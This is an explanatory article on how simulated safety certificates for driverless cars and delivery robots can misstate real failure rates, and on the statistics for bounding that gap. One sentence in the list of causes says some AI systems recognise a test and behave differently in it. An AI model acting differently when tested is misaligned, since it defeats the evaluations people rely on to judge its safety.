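# The sim-to-real gap in safety certification: when simulated outcomes differ from real ones

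## What a simulated safety certificate claims

A simulated safety certificate is a claim about how often an AI system will fail in the real world, based wholly or partly on computer simulations. Developers of driverless cars, delivery robots and software agents run the system through many simulated situations, score each run as a failure or a success, and report a failure rate with a margin of error. The margin accounts for chance in which situations were tried, but not for any average difference between simulated and real outcomes. That difference is the sim-to-real gap, and running the simulator for longer does not reduce it.

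### Why developers test in simulation

A nearly finished system rarely fails, so measuring its failure rate takes a great deal of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much testing driverless cars would need. American traffic at the time produced 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the chance of driving n miles without one is R^n, and n miles without a death support the claim that the car is at least that reliable with confidence C = 1 − R^n. Solving for n at 95% confidence gives about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. This is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about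 400 years.

Real fleets have since come close to the smaller figure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That was more than enough to compare injury rates. Its cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The distance was still too short for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Waymo also accumulated these miles after release, over many successive versions of its software, and pools them because splitting them up would weaken the statistics. A developer deciding whether to release a new version has no such miles for that version.

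Real trials can also do harm. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) concerns a car that performs J-turns, in which a reversing car swings round to face the other way. A failed J-turn can end in a spin, a rollover or a collision, so the researchers used simulation to choose where a real test would be least risky. Their real runs reached at most 5.6 metres per second, compared with 12.8 in simulation. The caution was sensible, but it meant that the fastest turns, where a crash would be worst, were tested only in simulation.

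Simulation removes the danger and most of the cost of testing, and it lets testers stage emergencies on demand. It can also find faults without being very accurate. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) cites work in which a crude simulator exposed bugs in a robot's navigation software. Engineers can confirm such bugs by other means. A failure rate is harder to establish, because its accuracy depends on how closely simulated outcomes match real ones.

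### Scenarios, outcomes and residual risk

A *scenario*, x, is one test situation. For a small robot that delivers parcels along city pavements, it includes a route, a starting position, the weather and the people on the way. An *outcome function*, f(x), scores what happens in the scenario. Here, f(x) = 1 if the robot collides with someone or something and 0 if it does not. This score doesn't measure whether the robot delivers its parcels, so a robot that freezes whenever it sees a pedestrian can score 0 in every scenario while delivering nothing. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety in simulators learned from data, therefore recommends that researchers report safety and capability together, and state which hazard they count and over what length of time.

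The *operational distribution* is how often each scenario occurs in real use. If one trip in five crosses a road, road crossings have a weight of 20%. The *residual risk* is the average of f over this distribution. For a yes-or-no score, it is the real failure rate. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines residual risk this way, except that its "scenario" means the whole sequence of events in a run, including the robot's own behaviour. The paper cites one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft and one per 10,000 items for robots that handle goods as examples of acceptable levels.

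A *certificate* is a statement that the residual risk, or some other average outcome, lies within a stated bound at a stated confidence. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) express it as an interval that contains the true average with at least a chosen probability, commonly 95%. This *confidence level* describes the procedure, meaning that if a tester repeated the whole experiment many times and computed a new interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true average.

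For safety, often only the upper end of the confidence interval matters, as in "this robot collides on at most 1 trip in 10,000, with 95% confidence". By the formula above, supporting that claim takes about 30,000 consecutive trips without a collision. One robot making 20 trips a day would need about four years. A simulator can run 30,000 trips far faster, but they certify only the rate of collisions in simulation.

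### The two parts of the gap

A simulator replaces the real outcome function, f_real(x), with a *simulated outcome function*, f_sim(x). The tester may also replace the real mix of scenarios with another one. Let P be the operational distribution, Q the mix that the tester simulates, and E_P and E_Q the averages over each. The gap is then

E_P[f_real] − E_Q[f_sim] = E_P[f_real − f_sim] + (E_P[f_sim] − E_Q[f_sim]).

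The right-hand side only subtracts and adds back E_P[f_sim], the failure rate that the simulator would show on the real mix. The term E_P[f_real − f_sim] is the outcome part: how far real and simulated results differ, on average, over the scenarios that really occur. The bracket is the mix part, and it can be large even if the simulator gets every single scenario right. (A theorem of He and colleagues divides the error into three, with sampling error as one of the pieces.)

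Suppose a robot collides only at road crossings. In reality, 20% of its trips cross a road and 5% of those end in a collision, so its residual risk is 1.0%. In the simulator, only 10% of trips in the tester's mix cross a road and 2% of those end in a collision, so the simulated rate is 0.2%. The gap is 0.8 percentage points. The difference in outcomes accounts for 0.6 points (20% of trips times a 3-point difference in collision rate), and the difference in trip mix accounts for the other 0.2.

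More simulation makes this worse in one respect. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that Chen and Weng review, gives a 95% interval that extends √(ln 40 / 2n) on either side of the observed average after n runs. With 10,000 simulated trips and an observed rate of 0.2%, the interval reaches up to about 1.6% and happens to include the real rate of 1.0%, so the certificate is true. With a million trips and the same observed rate, the *sampling error*, which comes from running a finite number of tests, is ten times smaller. The interval then stops at 0.34%, below the real rate, so the certificate is false.

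The two parts need different repairs. A tester who knows the real mix of scenarios and has simulated some of every kind can remove the mix part by reweighting the results, without changing the simulator. Waymo does something similar when it compares its cars with human drivers. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in its San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the comparison means little unless the human figures are weighted to match where Waymo's cars drive. However, the mileage records are annual averages, so Waymo cannot use them to adjust for time of day, although crash rates tend to be higher late at night. The outcome part is harder to repair because reweighting cannot correct errors in f_sim.

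### Why a simulated run can end differently

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list several dozen causes, many of which would apply to the delivery robot.

- **Sensors.** Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to each reading. Real noise changes with temperature, lighting, motion and the surface in view.
- **Physics.** Simulators simplify friction and contact, and they rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and leaves the motors weaker than the software expects. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that opens a drawer easily in simulation and stalls in a real office kitchen, because the real drawer has a soft-close damper that the simulated one lacks.
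- **Other people.** Simulated pedestrians usually follow set paths with a few basic reactions. Real ones hesitate, turn back, or walk up to look at the robot.
- **Measurement.** A simulator can score a run from exact collision data that no real sensor supplies, so a light brush against a coat may count in f_sim and go unnoticed in f_real. A simulated run that stops after 60 seconds also misses whatever happens at 70. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) treats a mismatch in the score as a gap of its own, alongside mismatches in physics and in observation.
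- **The system itself.** Real robots often carry safeguards that their simulated versions lack, and some AI systems can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

Small errors can have large effects when the score is yes or no. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, warns that even minor inaccuracies in a model can propagate and change the outcome significantly. If a simulated robot stops three centimetres short of someone's foot, but the simulation underestimates its braking distance by four centimetres, the real robot would hit the foot and the score would change from 0 to 1.

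### Differences that cancel

The average difference between simulated and real outcomes can be zero even when they disagree in individual scenarios. Suppose the tester runs the same 100 scenarios once in simulation and once on the pavement, making each scenario a *paired trial*. Five scenarios fail only in simulation, and another five fail only on the pavement. The difference f_real − f_sim is then −1 in the first five, +1 in the second five and 0 in the other ninety. The signed average is (5 − 5)/100 = 0, but the average absolute difference, which ignores the sign of each disagreement, is 10/100 = 0.10.

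The five scenarios at +1 are *false clearances*, which pass in simulation but fail in reality. The five at −1 are false alarms, which do the reverse. Roboticists encounter both. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a workshop report, attributes two problems at least partly to the sim-to-real gap: faults appear in the field after extensive simulation, and faults found in simulation are often unlikely to occur in the field.

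In this example, the simulation correctly shows that the robot fails on 5% of trips in this particular mix, but it doesn't support claims about any one kind of trip. If the real failures all happened among ten rainy crossings and the simulated ones among ten glass-fronted entrances, a certificate for rainy crossings alone would rest on zero simulated failures, even though the real robot fails on half of those crossings. The overall rate can also become wrong when the mix changes. If a wet autumn raises rainy crossings from 10% of trips to 30%, replacing trips where nothing goes wrong, the real failure rate rises to 15% while the simulated rate stays at 5%. Even with the original mix, an engineer who fixed all five simulated failures would reduce the simulated rate to zero, but the real robot would still fail on 5% of its trips.

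The two averages stand in a fixed relation:

|E_P[f_real − f_sim]| ≤ E_P[|f_real − f_sim|].

The size of the signed average therefore cannot exceed the absolute average, and the two are equal in size when every disagreement runs in the same direction. If the absolute average is 0.02, the real failure rate is within two percentage points of the simulated rate on the same mix. A signed average of 0 does not limit the absolute average. For yes-or-no scores, the share of false clearances is half the sum of the two averages, here (0 + 0.10)/2 = 0.05. But the absolute average also depends on the mix, and it doubles to 0.20 in the wet autumn.

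Published definitions do not always make clear which quantity they refer to. The "performance gap" of Aljalbout and colleagues is the absolute difference between average performance in simulation and average performance in reality. Because the absolute value is taken after averaging, differences in opposite directions can cancel, and in the 100-scenario example the gap is zero. The absolute value also removes the sign, which would show whether performance was better in simulation or in reality.

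Chance can raise the absolute average even when the simulator is perfect. The example assumes that a scenario ends the same way every time, but real scenarios often don't. If a robot fails at random on 5% of runs in every scenario, and a perfect simulator reproduces that behavior, a single real run and a single simulated run will still disagree 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. Ten disagreements across 100 scenarios, each run once in reality and once in simulation, are about what a perfect simulator would produce. Only repeated runs of the same scenarios could show whether the real and simulated failures are concentrated in different scenarios.

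### Optimistic and pessimistic simulators

The direction of the gap matters because people act on the certificate. Suppose a city allows delivery robots that collide on at most 1% of trips. An *optimistic* simulator shows fewer failures than occur in reality, so a robot with a real collision rate of 1.5% may score 0.5% and be allowed on the streets. A *pessimistic* simulator shows more, so a robot with a real rate of 0.5% may score 1.5% and be rejected. That mistake wastes money and time, and may allow accidents that a safer robot would have prevented. But a certificate that gives 1.5% as an upper limit is still true, because the real rate is lower.

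There is some reason to expect simulated results to be optimistic by default, at least for systems that learned their behaviour in a simulator. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that a robot can do very well in simulation by exploiting inaccuracies in the model. Scores earned that way do not carry over to the street, where those inaccuracies are absent. *Towards Safe World Models* adds that ordinary simulation does not by itself capture rare physical events, the dynamics of motors or the responses of people. Most such omissions probably hide failures, but some make the simulator look pessimistic, as when the real robot has an emergency stop that nobody simulated.

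Simulated results can correlate strongly with real ones and still be consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. *Physical AI* reports a correlation of 0.78 between real success rates and those measured inside WorldGym, a simulator built from a video model. Correlation shows whether robots that do better in simulation also tend to do better in reality, which is useful for choosing among them. But a simulator that showed exactly half of every robot's real failures would correlate perfectly with reality while dangerously underestimating how often each robot fails.

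A simulator that errs on the side of caution overall can still miss dangers in particular scenarios. If it produces eight false alarms and three false clearances in 100 scenarios, it overstates the failure rate by five percentage points but still passes three trips that end in a collision in reality.

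## How the gap enters a proof that risk is below a threshold

A city that allows delivery robots only if they collide on fewer than 1 trip in 10,000 needs to know both the simulated collision rate and how far the real rate could lie above it. In a paper first posted in June 2025, He and colleagues expressed that requirement as an inequality. Their subject is embodied AI, which controls a physical machine such as a car, a robot or a medical device. They argue that the two usual ways of showing such a machine to be safe fall short. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system never fails, but complex machines meet too many unusual situations for a proof to cover them all. Testing can handle complex machines, but passing tests doesn't prove any limit on how often they will fail in use. He and colleagues propose a middle course, which is to prove that the residual risk is below a threshold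 θ.

### Deriving the inequality

Let R(φ, π) be the failure rate of a system φ in an environment π. For the delivery robot, φ covers its software, sensors, motors and brakes, and π covers the streets, the weather and the pedestrians. A hat marks the simulated version of each. The city cares about R(φ, π), while the simulator can only reveal R(φ̂, π̂). Between them lies R(φ, π̂), the failure rate of the real robot in the simulated environment. Adding and subtracting this middle term gives

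R(φ, π) = R(φ̂, π̂) + [R(φ, π̂) − R(φ̂, π̂)] + [R(φ, π) − R(φ, π̂)].

The first bracket is the system error, because only the robot changes in it, and the second is the environment error, because only the surroundings change.

The tester doesn't know R(φ̂, π̂) exactly either. After n simulated runs there is only an observed failure rate, F, and the difference R(φ̂, π̂) − F is the sampling error. Since any of the three errors could be positive, He and colleagues take the absolute value of each and add them all to the observed rate. The residual risk is certainly below the threshold if

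F + |sampling error| + |system error| + |environment error| < θ.

In the road-crossing example, the real collision rate is 1.0% and the simulated rate is 0.2%. A crossing ends in a collision 5% of the time in reality and 2% in simulation. Suppose the robot's brakes explain this difference. Only 10% of simulated trips cross a road, so the real robot in the simulated environment would collide on 10% × 5% = 0.5% of trips. The system error is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 percentage points, and the environment error is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 percentage points.

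Testers can sometimes measure the middle term. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which a physical car responds to a partly or fully virtual environment. These tests remove much of the system error but not the environment error.

The absolute values make the inequality conservative. If a simulator overestimates the failure rate by 0.3 points, the inequality still adds 0.3 points to the simulated rate, even though the real rate is lower than the simulated one. A tester who can prove that an error only makes the simulator overestimate failures may leave that error out.

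### Whole histories in place of starting situations

The score f has no hat in this derivation because it is the same function in simulation and in reality. He and colleagues define a "scenario" as the whole history of a run, so a history that contains a collision scores 1 whether it happens in the simulator or on the road. The simulator's errors are in how often it produces each history.

When the robot brakes for someone's foot in simulation, it stops just short, and that history scores 0. On real pavement it touches the foot, and that history scores 1. If x stands only for the starting situation, the same difference becomes f_sim(x) = 0 and f_real(x) = 1. Averaging f over all the histories that can follow from x gives f_sim(x) in simulation and f_real(x) in reality, so the total gap is the same in both notations.

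The two notations divide the gap differently. A pedestrian who suddenly steps sideways counts toward the environment error here, but toward the outcome part in the earlier notation if x only fixes where everyone starts. The order of subtraction also changes the split. In the road-crossing example, the outcome part was 0.6 points and the mix part 0.2. Here the system error is 0.3 and the environment error 0.5, because the system error counts the extra collisions over the simulated share of crossings (10%) and the outcome part counts them over the real share (20%). The total is 0.8 points either way, but whether a developer finds that most of the gap comes from an unrealistic mix of trips depends partly on the order of subtraction.

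### A certificate for 1 collision in 10,000 trips

Set θ at 1 in 10,000, and suppose that a million simulated trips end in 50 collisions. The observed rate is 5 in 100,000, and an exact binomial calculation puts the 95% upper bound at about 6.3 in 100,000. (He and colleagues estimate the sampling error with the central limit theorem, which treats the observed average as roughly normal. They acknowledge that this gives no guaranteed bound. It also breaks down if the simulator shows no failures, because the estimated error is then zero.)

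This now leaves 3.7 in 100,000 for the system and environment errors together. If the gap is really 1 in 10,000, the true collision rate is about 15 in 100,000, and the certificate is false. It would be false even if the simulated robot never collided, because the gap alone reaches the threshold. In general, a tester who can show only that the gap is at most B cannot certify a threshold below B, however long the simulator runs.

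Faster simulation methods have the same floor. *Importance sampling* runs dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) used an adaptive version to estimate a driving system's accident probability, and reported a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world testing. The method greatly reduces sampling error, but it still estimates the accident probability in the simulator, under a modelled distribution of ordinary traffic.

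### The cost of checking the simulator by real trials

To keep the certificate valid, the tester could use paired trials to try to show that the gap is at most the remaining 3.7 in 100,000. The gap equals the share of false clearances minus the share of false alarms, so it cannot exceed the share of false clearances. If n trials produce no false clearances, the *rule of three*, a simple approximation of the formula for failure-free driving, gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on that share. Lowering the bound to 3.7 in 100,000 takes 3/0.000037, or about 81,000, paired trials without a false clearance.

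By the same rule, 30,000 real trips without a collision would certify the robot without a simulator. Every paired trial includes a real trip, so checking the simulator takes nearly three times as much real driving as certifying the robot directly. Strictly, it takes even more, because two statements that each hold with 95% confidence are only guaranteed to hold together with 90% confidence. Raising that to 95% takes about 108,000 pairs.

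The result holds for other numbers too, because subtracting the simulated rate from the threshold θ always leaves less than θ, and 3 divided by that remainder is more than 3/θ. Unlimited simulation would help a little by removing the sampling error, but the tester would still need 60,000 pairs.

Both routes also depend partly on chance. A robot whose real collision rate is 5 in 100,000 has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trips without a collision. Paired trials can tolerate real collisions as long as the simulator also shows a collision in the same scenario. But if collisions happen at random, even a perfect simulator will produce about four false clearances in 81,000 pairs. Some methods allow for such disagreements, including Risk Estimation Fidelity for driving simulators and paired estimators for robots. But a few hundred ordinary trips provide almost no information about an event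 that happens four times in 100,000, so any method that needs only a few hundred trips must rely on other information.

### Setting aside a region proved safe

He and colleagues would get some of that information from formal verification. They set aside a set of scenarios, Ω, in which engineers can prove the system never fails, and apply the inequality only to the remaining scenarios. For the delivery robot, Ω might contain trips along empty pavements at walking pace.

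Suppose Ω covers 90% of trips. All the collisions then happen in the other 10%, where the rate per trip is ten times higher. A million simulated trips outside Ω would produce about 500 collisions instead of 50. Multiplying by the 10% share gives an upper bound for all trips of 5.4 in 100,000, down from 6.3. The reduction in real trials is larger, because the tester can run them all outside Ω. About 6,500 paired trials would be enough, or 3,000 real trips without a collision.

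The region Ω does not reduce the system and environment errors, because the paper's proof shows that f is zero throughout Ω, so trips there never contributed to either error. Another version of the paper, which compares a real score f with a simulated score f̂, argues that the error in the score also shrinks, since any false alarms inside Ω drop out. That holds if the simulator is pessimistic outside Ω, but it can fail if the simulator is optimistic there. Suppose there are ten real collisions, all outside Ω, and ten simulated ones, six outside Ω and four false alarms inside it. Over all trips the totals agree, so the error is zero. Excluding Ω leaves ten real collisions against six simulated ones, so the measured error grows and reveals an undercount that the false alarms had hidden.

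A proof that the robot always stops in time assumes a braking distance and a sensor range that must also hold on a real pavement, and He and colleagues concede that real systems may still fail in scenarios that engineers verified with a model. If such failures happened on 1 in 10,000 trips inside Ω, they would add 9 in 100,000 to the residual risk, but the inequality has no term for them. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich has suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions.

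### Cheaper evidence about the simulator

Checking a simulator with yes-or-no scores takes many trials, because nearly every paired trial yields two zeros. Physical measurements provide more information per trial. Winkelmann, Vasconi and Müller (2022), in *Transfer Importance Sampling*, simulate a car travelling at about 6 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out, with a tyre-road friction of 0.9 on a dry road and 0.5 in the heaviest rain. The usual braking formula, v²/2gμ, gives stopping distances of about 2.0 metres on the dry road and 3.7 metres in the rain. A simulator that assumed dry roads would therefore understate the stopping distance by at most about 1.6 metres, and a run that ended with more than that distance to spare should also end safely in the rain. Engineers can check the friction figures with brake tests, without waiting for a collision. This argument covers only friction,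 but rain also affects whether the car's cameras detect the pedestrian.

Near misses also provide evidence about crash risk. He and colleagues describe a method based on the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, where a value below zero means a crash. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, can be used to extrapolate from the closest near misses to the probability of a crash. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so the method needs less driving. He and colleagues warn that its assumptions often fail in practice.

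Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of new trials needed. A tester with 50,000 clean paired trials from the previous software version might count them towards the 81,000. That is reasonable only if the update hasn't changed where the simulator goes wrong, which is hard to know when the update changes how the robot drives.

Finally, the tester can concentrate real trials on the trips where false clearances could occur. If those were only 1% of trips, 810 paired trials there would replace the 81,000. (If all real collisions were confined to the same 1%, 300 collision-free real trips there would certify the robot directly, so checking the simulator would still take more real trials than testing the robot without it.) Identifying that 1% is difficult. In the method of Winkelmann and colleagues, a test setup that is easier to run predicts which scenarios are likely to end in a collision,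 and a more trustworthy one then runs mostly those scenarios. The final estimate uses the trustworthy results, weighted by how often each scenario really occurs. Errors in the first setup therefore make the method less efficient but don't bias the estimate, as long as every scenario that could fail has some chance of being selected.

Their demonstration used a two-dimensional simulator to choose cases for a three-dimensional one, which took about 90 seconds per run. They propose using a three-dimensional simulator to choose cases for a proving ground in the same way. They warn that if the trustworthy setup contains a cluster of accidents that never appears in the simulator used to choose cases, the tester hardly ever looks there. The estimate then seems to settle at a low value, but jumps when a test finally lands in the cluster. Raising the smallest predicted probabilities guards against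 this, but it uses more of the tests in the trustworthy setup on scenarios without accidents.

### Estimating the two simulation errors

He and colleagues regard testing in the real operating environment as ideal for estimating the system error, but recognise that it doesn't scale. They suggest comparing control actions between simulation and reality instead. Steering and braking commands are easy to record, but the inequality requires an error in failure rate, and nobody has a general formula for converting differences in commands into that error. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap in automated driving and stress that reducing a discrepancy does not by itself establish that simulated and physical tests give the same verdict. Only 61 of the studies reported measurements from more than one of four categories: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety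 outcomes.

The version of the paper with a simulated score also proposes to multiply each simulated score by a weight learned from all the test results so far. No weight can correct a false clearance, because its simulated score is 0 and stays 0 when multiplied. Larger weights on the collisions that the simulator does show could correct the total, but the tester would already need a good estimate of the real collision rate to choose them.

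The same version bounds the environment error by the largest error in the probability of any single scenario, multiplied by the sum of f over all scenarios. Suppose the tester sorts every possible history into a million cells, 10,000 of which contain a collision. To keep the environment error within 3.7 in 100,000, the bound requires every cell's probability to be right to within 3.7 in a billion. By the rule of three, showing that even one cell is that rare would take about 810 million recorded trips in which it never occurs. He and colleagues expect data on the worst scenarios to be extremely scarce.

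Artificially generated dangerous scenarios can make up for a shortage of real ones, but they can also introduce errors. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), simulations built for this purpose often leave out people's emergency responses and so produce unrealistically aggressive collisions. He et al. describe their approach as statistically consistent with the real world because it samples from a precise model of the environment. The environment error measures that precision, so a tester would have to demonstrate the consistency.

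They also point to *density ratios*, which would correct the failure rate without a separate bound on each error. The density ratio r(x) is the probability of a history in reality divided by its probability in simulation. Averaging r(x)f(x) over simulated runs gives the real failure rate, provided the simulator can produce every kind of failure that can happen in reality. If all 50 simulated collisions were of kinds three times as common in reality, the corrected rate would be 15 in 100,000, and the tester would know to withhold the certificate.

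One common way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to tell real runs from simulated ones. But a robot that has never collided provides no real examples of collisions, so the classifier has to extrapolate from trips without them. The classifier also can't correct for histories that the simulator never produces. If no simulated pedestrian ever crouches behind the robot to tie a shoelace, the corrected rate omits collisions with real pedestrians who do, however accurate the ratio is elsewhere.

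## Checking a driving simulator with a small set of road tests

A few hundred road trips provide almost no evidence about collisions that happen once in 10,000 trips, but they do provide evidence about more common events such as near-misses. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a small sample of road trips to check a simulator for autonomous cars, then doing most of the testing in the simulator. Developers often test these cars on selected dangerous scenarios, but passing them all doesn't show how often a car would fail in ordinary traffic.

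### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Zhao and colleagues call the residual risk the *probability of failure per scenario*, where the scenario is drawn at random from the operational distribution. The tester can count any event as a failure, from a crash to a near-miss.

Let p_real be the car's true failure rate on the road, and p_sim the rate that unlimited simulation would show. A finite number of tests gives only the observed rates, F_real and F_sim. The simulator has *Risk Estimation Fidelity* (REF) for a tolerance ε and an error probability α if

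Pr(|F_sim − F_real| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

In words, the two observed rates differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − α. Their difference splits into three parts:

F_sim − F_real = (F_sim − p_sim) + (p_sim − p_real) + (p_real − F_real).

The outer brackets are the sampling errors of the simulated tests and the road tests. The middle bracket is the simulator's bias, which is the sim-to-real gap with its sign reversed. To reduce this bias, the tester has to change the simulator or its mix of scenarios.

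The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run a fixed number of road scenarios and compute F_real.
2. Run the simulator and compute F_sim in the same way.
3. Check whether the simulator meets the chosen ε and α.
4. If it fails, run more simulated scenarios and check again, until it passes or extra runs stop helping.
5. If it still fails, alter the simulator and return to step 2.
6. If it never passes, find the smallest ε that the data do support.
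7. Once it passes, run the simulator on a large scale and use ε to allow for its bias.

### The worked example

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the procedure with invented data and report no physical trials. In their example, a tester runs 500 road scenarios, sampled from the operational distribution, and sees 17 near-misses, so F_real = 0.034. The simulator produces 45 near-misses in 2,000 comparable scenarios, so F_sim = 0.0225. The tester chooses ε = 0.02 and α = 0.05, so the two rates must be within two percentage points of each other with probability at least 0.95.

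To estimate that probability, Zhao and colleagues treat the difference between the rates as normally distributed. An observed rate F from n tests has a variance of about F(1 − F)/n, which is 6.57 × 10⁻⁵ for the road tests and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the simulated ones. The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, about 0.0088. A normal distribution with this standard error, centred on the observed difference of −0.0115, gives a probability of about 83% that the difference is between −0.02 and 0.02, so the simulator fails.

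| Simulator | Runs | Near-misses | Observed rate | Difference from road | Probability of a difference within 0.02 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 45 | 0.0225 | −0.0115 | 0.83 | Fails |
| Original, more runs | 4,000 | 102 | 0.0255 | −0.0085 | 0.91 | Fails |
| Reconfigured | 2,000 | 58 | 0.0290 | −0.0050 | Just over 0.95 | Passes |

Most of the rise in probability from 0.83 to 0.91 comes from the change in the simulated rate. If the rate had stayed at 0.0225, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only to 0.84, and unlimited runs only to 0.85, because the 500 road scenarios account for most of the uncertainty. The reconfigured simulator passes with 58 near-misses but would have failed with 57.

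The tester then runs the reconfigured simulator 50,000 times and sees 1,415 near-misses, a rate of 0.0283. The 95% interval for p_sim is 0.02685 to 0.02975. Extending it by 0.02 at each end to allow for bias gives 0.00685 to 0.04975 for p_real. This wider interval has a confidence of 90% because it requires both that the original interval contains p_sim and that the bias is at most 0.02, each of which has a nominal confidence of 95%.

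### What the road tests show without the simulator

Under the same normal approximation, the 500 road scenarios alone give a 90% confidence interval for p_real of about 0.021 to 0.047. This interval lies inside the one from the certified simulator and is about 60% as wide, so using the simulator did not make the estimate more precise.

Zhao and colleagues remark that their interval may be tighter on one side than an interval from road data. Here, it is looser on both sides when the two intervals have the same confidence level. Its upper end is about 0.0001 lower than that of the 95% interval from the road tests (0.0181 to 0.0499), but that interval has a higher confidence level.

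The observed road rate is uncertain by about 0.013 on either side. The simulator was meant to reduce that uncertainty, but the tolerance adds 0.02 on either side of the simulated rate, so the result would be less precise even with unlimited simulation.

A smaller tolerance would not solve the problem, because the road tests limit how small a tolerance the simulator can pass. The simulator passes at 95% only if ε is at least the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors of that difference. The 90% interval from the road tests alone extends 1.645 standard errors of the road rate on either side of that rate, and this standard error is never larger than that of the difference. If the simulator passes, an interval that extends ε on either side of the simulated rate used in the check therefore always contains the whole road-only interval.

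At this near-miss rate, 500 road scenarios would be too few to certify a tolerance below about 0.016, even if the two rates agreed exactly and simulation were unlimited. Certifying a tolerance of 0.005 would take about 5,000 road scenarios, which alone would give the failure rate to within about 0.004 at 90% confidence.

The simulator could still be useful for later versions of the car. If its bias stayed within 0.02 after a software update, a developer could estimate the new failure rate without new road tests, but the example provides no evidence that the bias would stay within that limit. The tester in the example also draws the road and simulated scenarios separately. Using the same scenarios for both could help, because failures that occur in both cancel when the tester subtracts one rate from the other.

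### From close estimates to a limit on the bias

The definition of REF uses the difference between observed rates, but the final interval requires a limit on the difference between true rates. Two observed rates can be close because the simulator is accurate or because the errors happen to cancel out. The probability of just over 0.95 in the example is how often new samples of the same sizes would agree to within 0.02 if the true bias were exactly −0.005. The tester doesn't know the true bias and has observed the difference between the rates only once.

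*Equivalence testing* is a standard way to judge whether the true difference is too small to matter. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, the tester first sets the limits within which a difference would not matter, then computes a 90% interval for the true difference. The tester declares the two quantities equivalent only if the whole interval lies within those limits. This keeps the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to about 5%.

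*Model validation using equivalence tests* (Robinson and Froese, 2004) recommends equivalence testing for checking models against field measurements, and demonstrates it on a model of forest growth. The more common test assumes that the model is acceptable, so a model is more likely to pass when the test has little power to detect errors. Equivalence testing assumes that the model is unacceptable unless the data provide enough evidence otherwise.

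The reconfigured simulator also passes an equivalence test. The 90% interval for its bias runs from about −0.0197 to 0.0097, just inside the limits of ±0.02. Any simulator that passes the REF calculation at 95% also passes an equivalence test with the same tolerance, so the calculation can support a limit on the true bias, although closeness alone cannot. This limit is loose because the simulator may still understate the near-miss rate by almost two percentage points, when the observed road rate is only 3.4%.

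This argument assumes that the tester chose the tolerance ε and the simulator without looking at the results. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), which applies the same rule to language-model simulations of people, recommends deriving the tolerance from the intended use and fixing it in advance. Zhao and colleagues also set ε before the check, but their procedure lets the tester keep changing the simulator after seeing the road results.

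### Adjusting the simulator until it passes

Step 5 returns to step 2, where the simulated tests begin, without repeating the road tests, so every altered simulator is checked against the same 17 near-misses in the same 500 road scenarios.

A simulator can then pass by luck. If the original simulator's 4,000 runs include the first 2,000, the second 2,000 contained 57 near-misses. The reconfigured simulator showed 58 in 2,000, so these figures are no evidence that the reconfiguration improved anything. A simulator with an unchanged true rate of 2.55% would show at least 58 near-misses in about one in six batches of 2,000 runs. In five attempts, it would more likely than not pass at least once.

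An engineer can also produce a pass deliberately. Suppose most real near-misses happen because the car brakes too late in the rain, which the simulator doesn't reproduce. The engineer makes the other simulated drivers more aggressive until the simulated near-miss rate rises from 2.25% to the real rate of 3.4%. With 2,000 runs, the check now gives a probability of about 0.97, even though the simulated near-misses have the wrong cause.

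For this version of the car and this mix of scenarios, an interval around the matched rate is still sound because it contains the road-only interval, but it only repeats the road result less precisely. The simulator can mislead a developer who uses it to judge something else. If a software update helps the car cope with aggressive drivers, the simulated near-miss rate will fall, but the car will still brake too late in the rain.

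Machine learning researchers call this problem overfitting to a *holdout set*, the data they set aside to check a model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that repeatedly revising an analysis in response to the same holdout set can easily overfit it to that set. They provide a method for reusing the set while keeping its results statistically valid. A simpler remedy is to adjust the simulator using one set of road tests and check it once on another.

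That remedy needs more road tests than the example has. If the tester used 250 of the 500 scenarios for adjustment and kept 250 for the final check, the simulator could not pass at a tolerance below about 0.022, even if the simulated and real rates matched exactly and simulation were unlimited. A final check at a tolerance of 0.02 would need at least 316 new road scenarios, and more if the rates differed at all.

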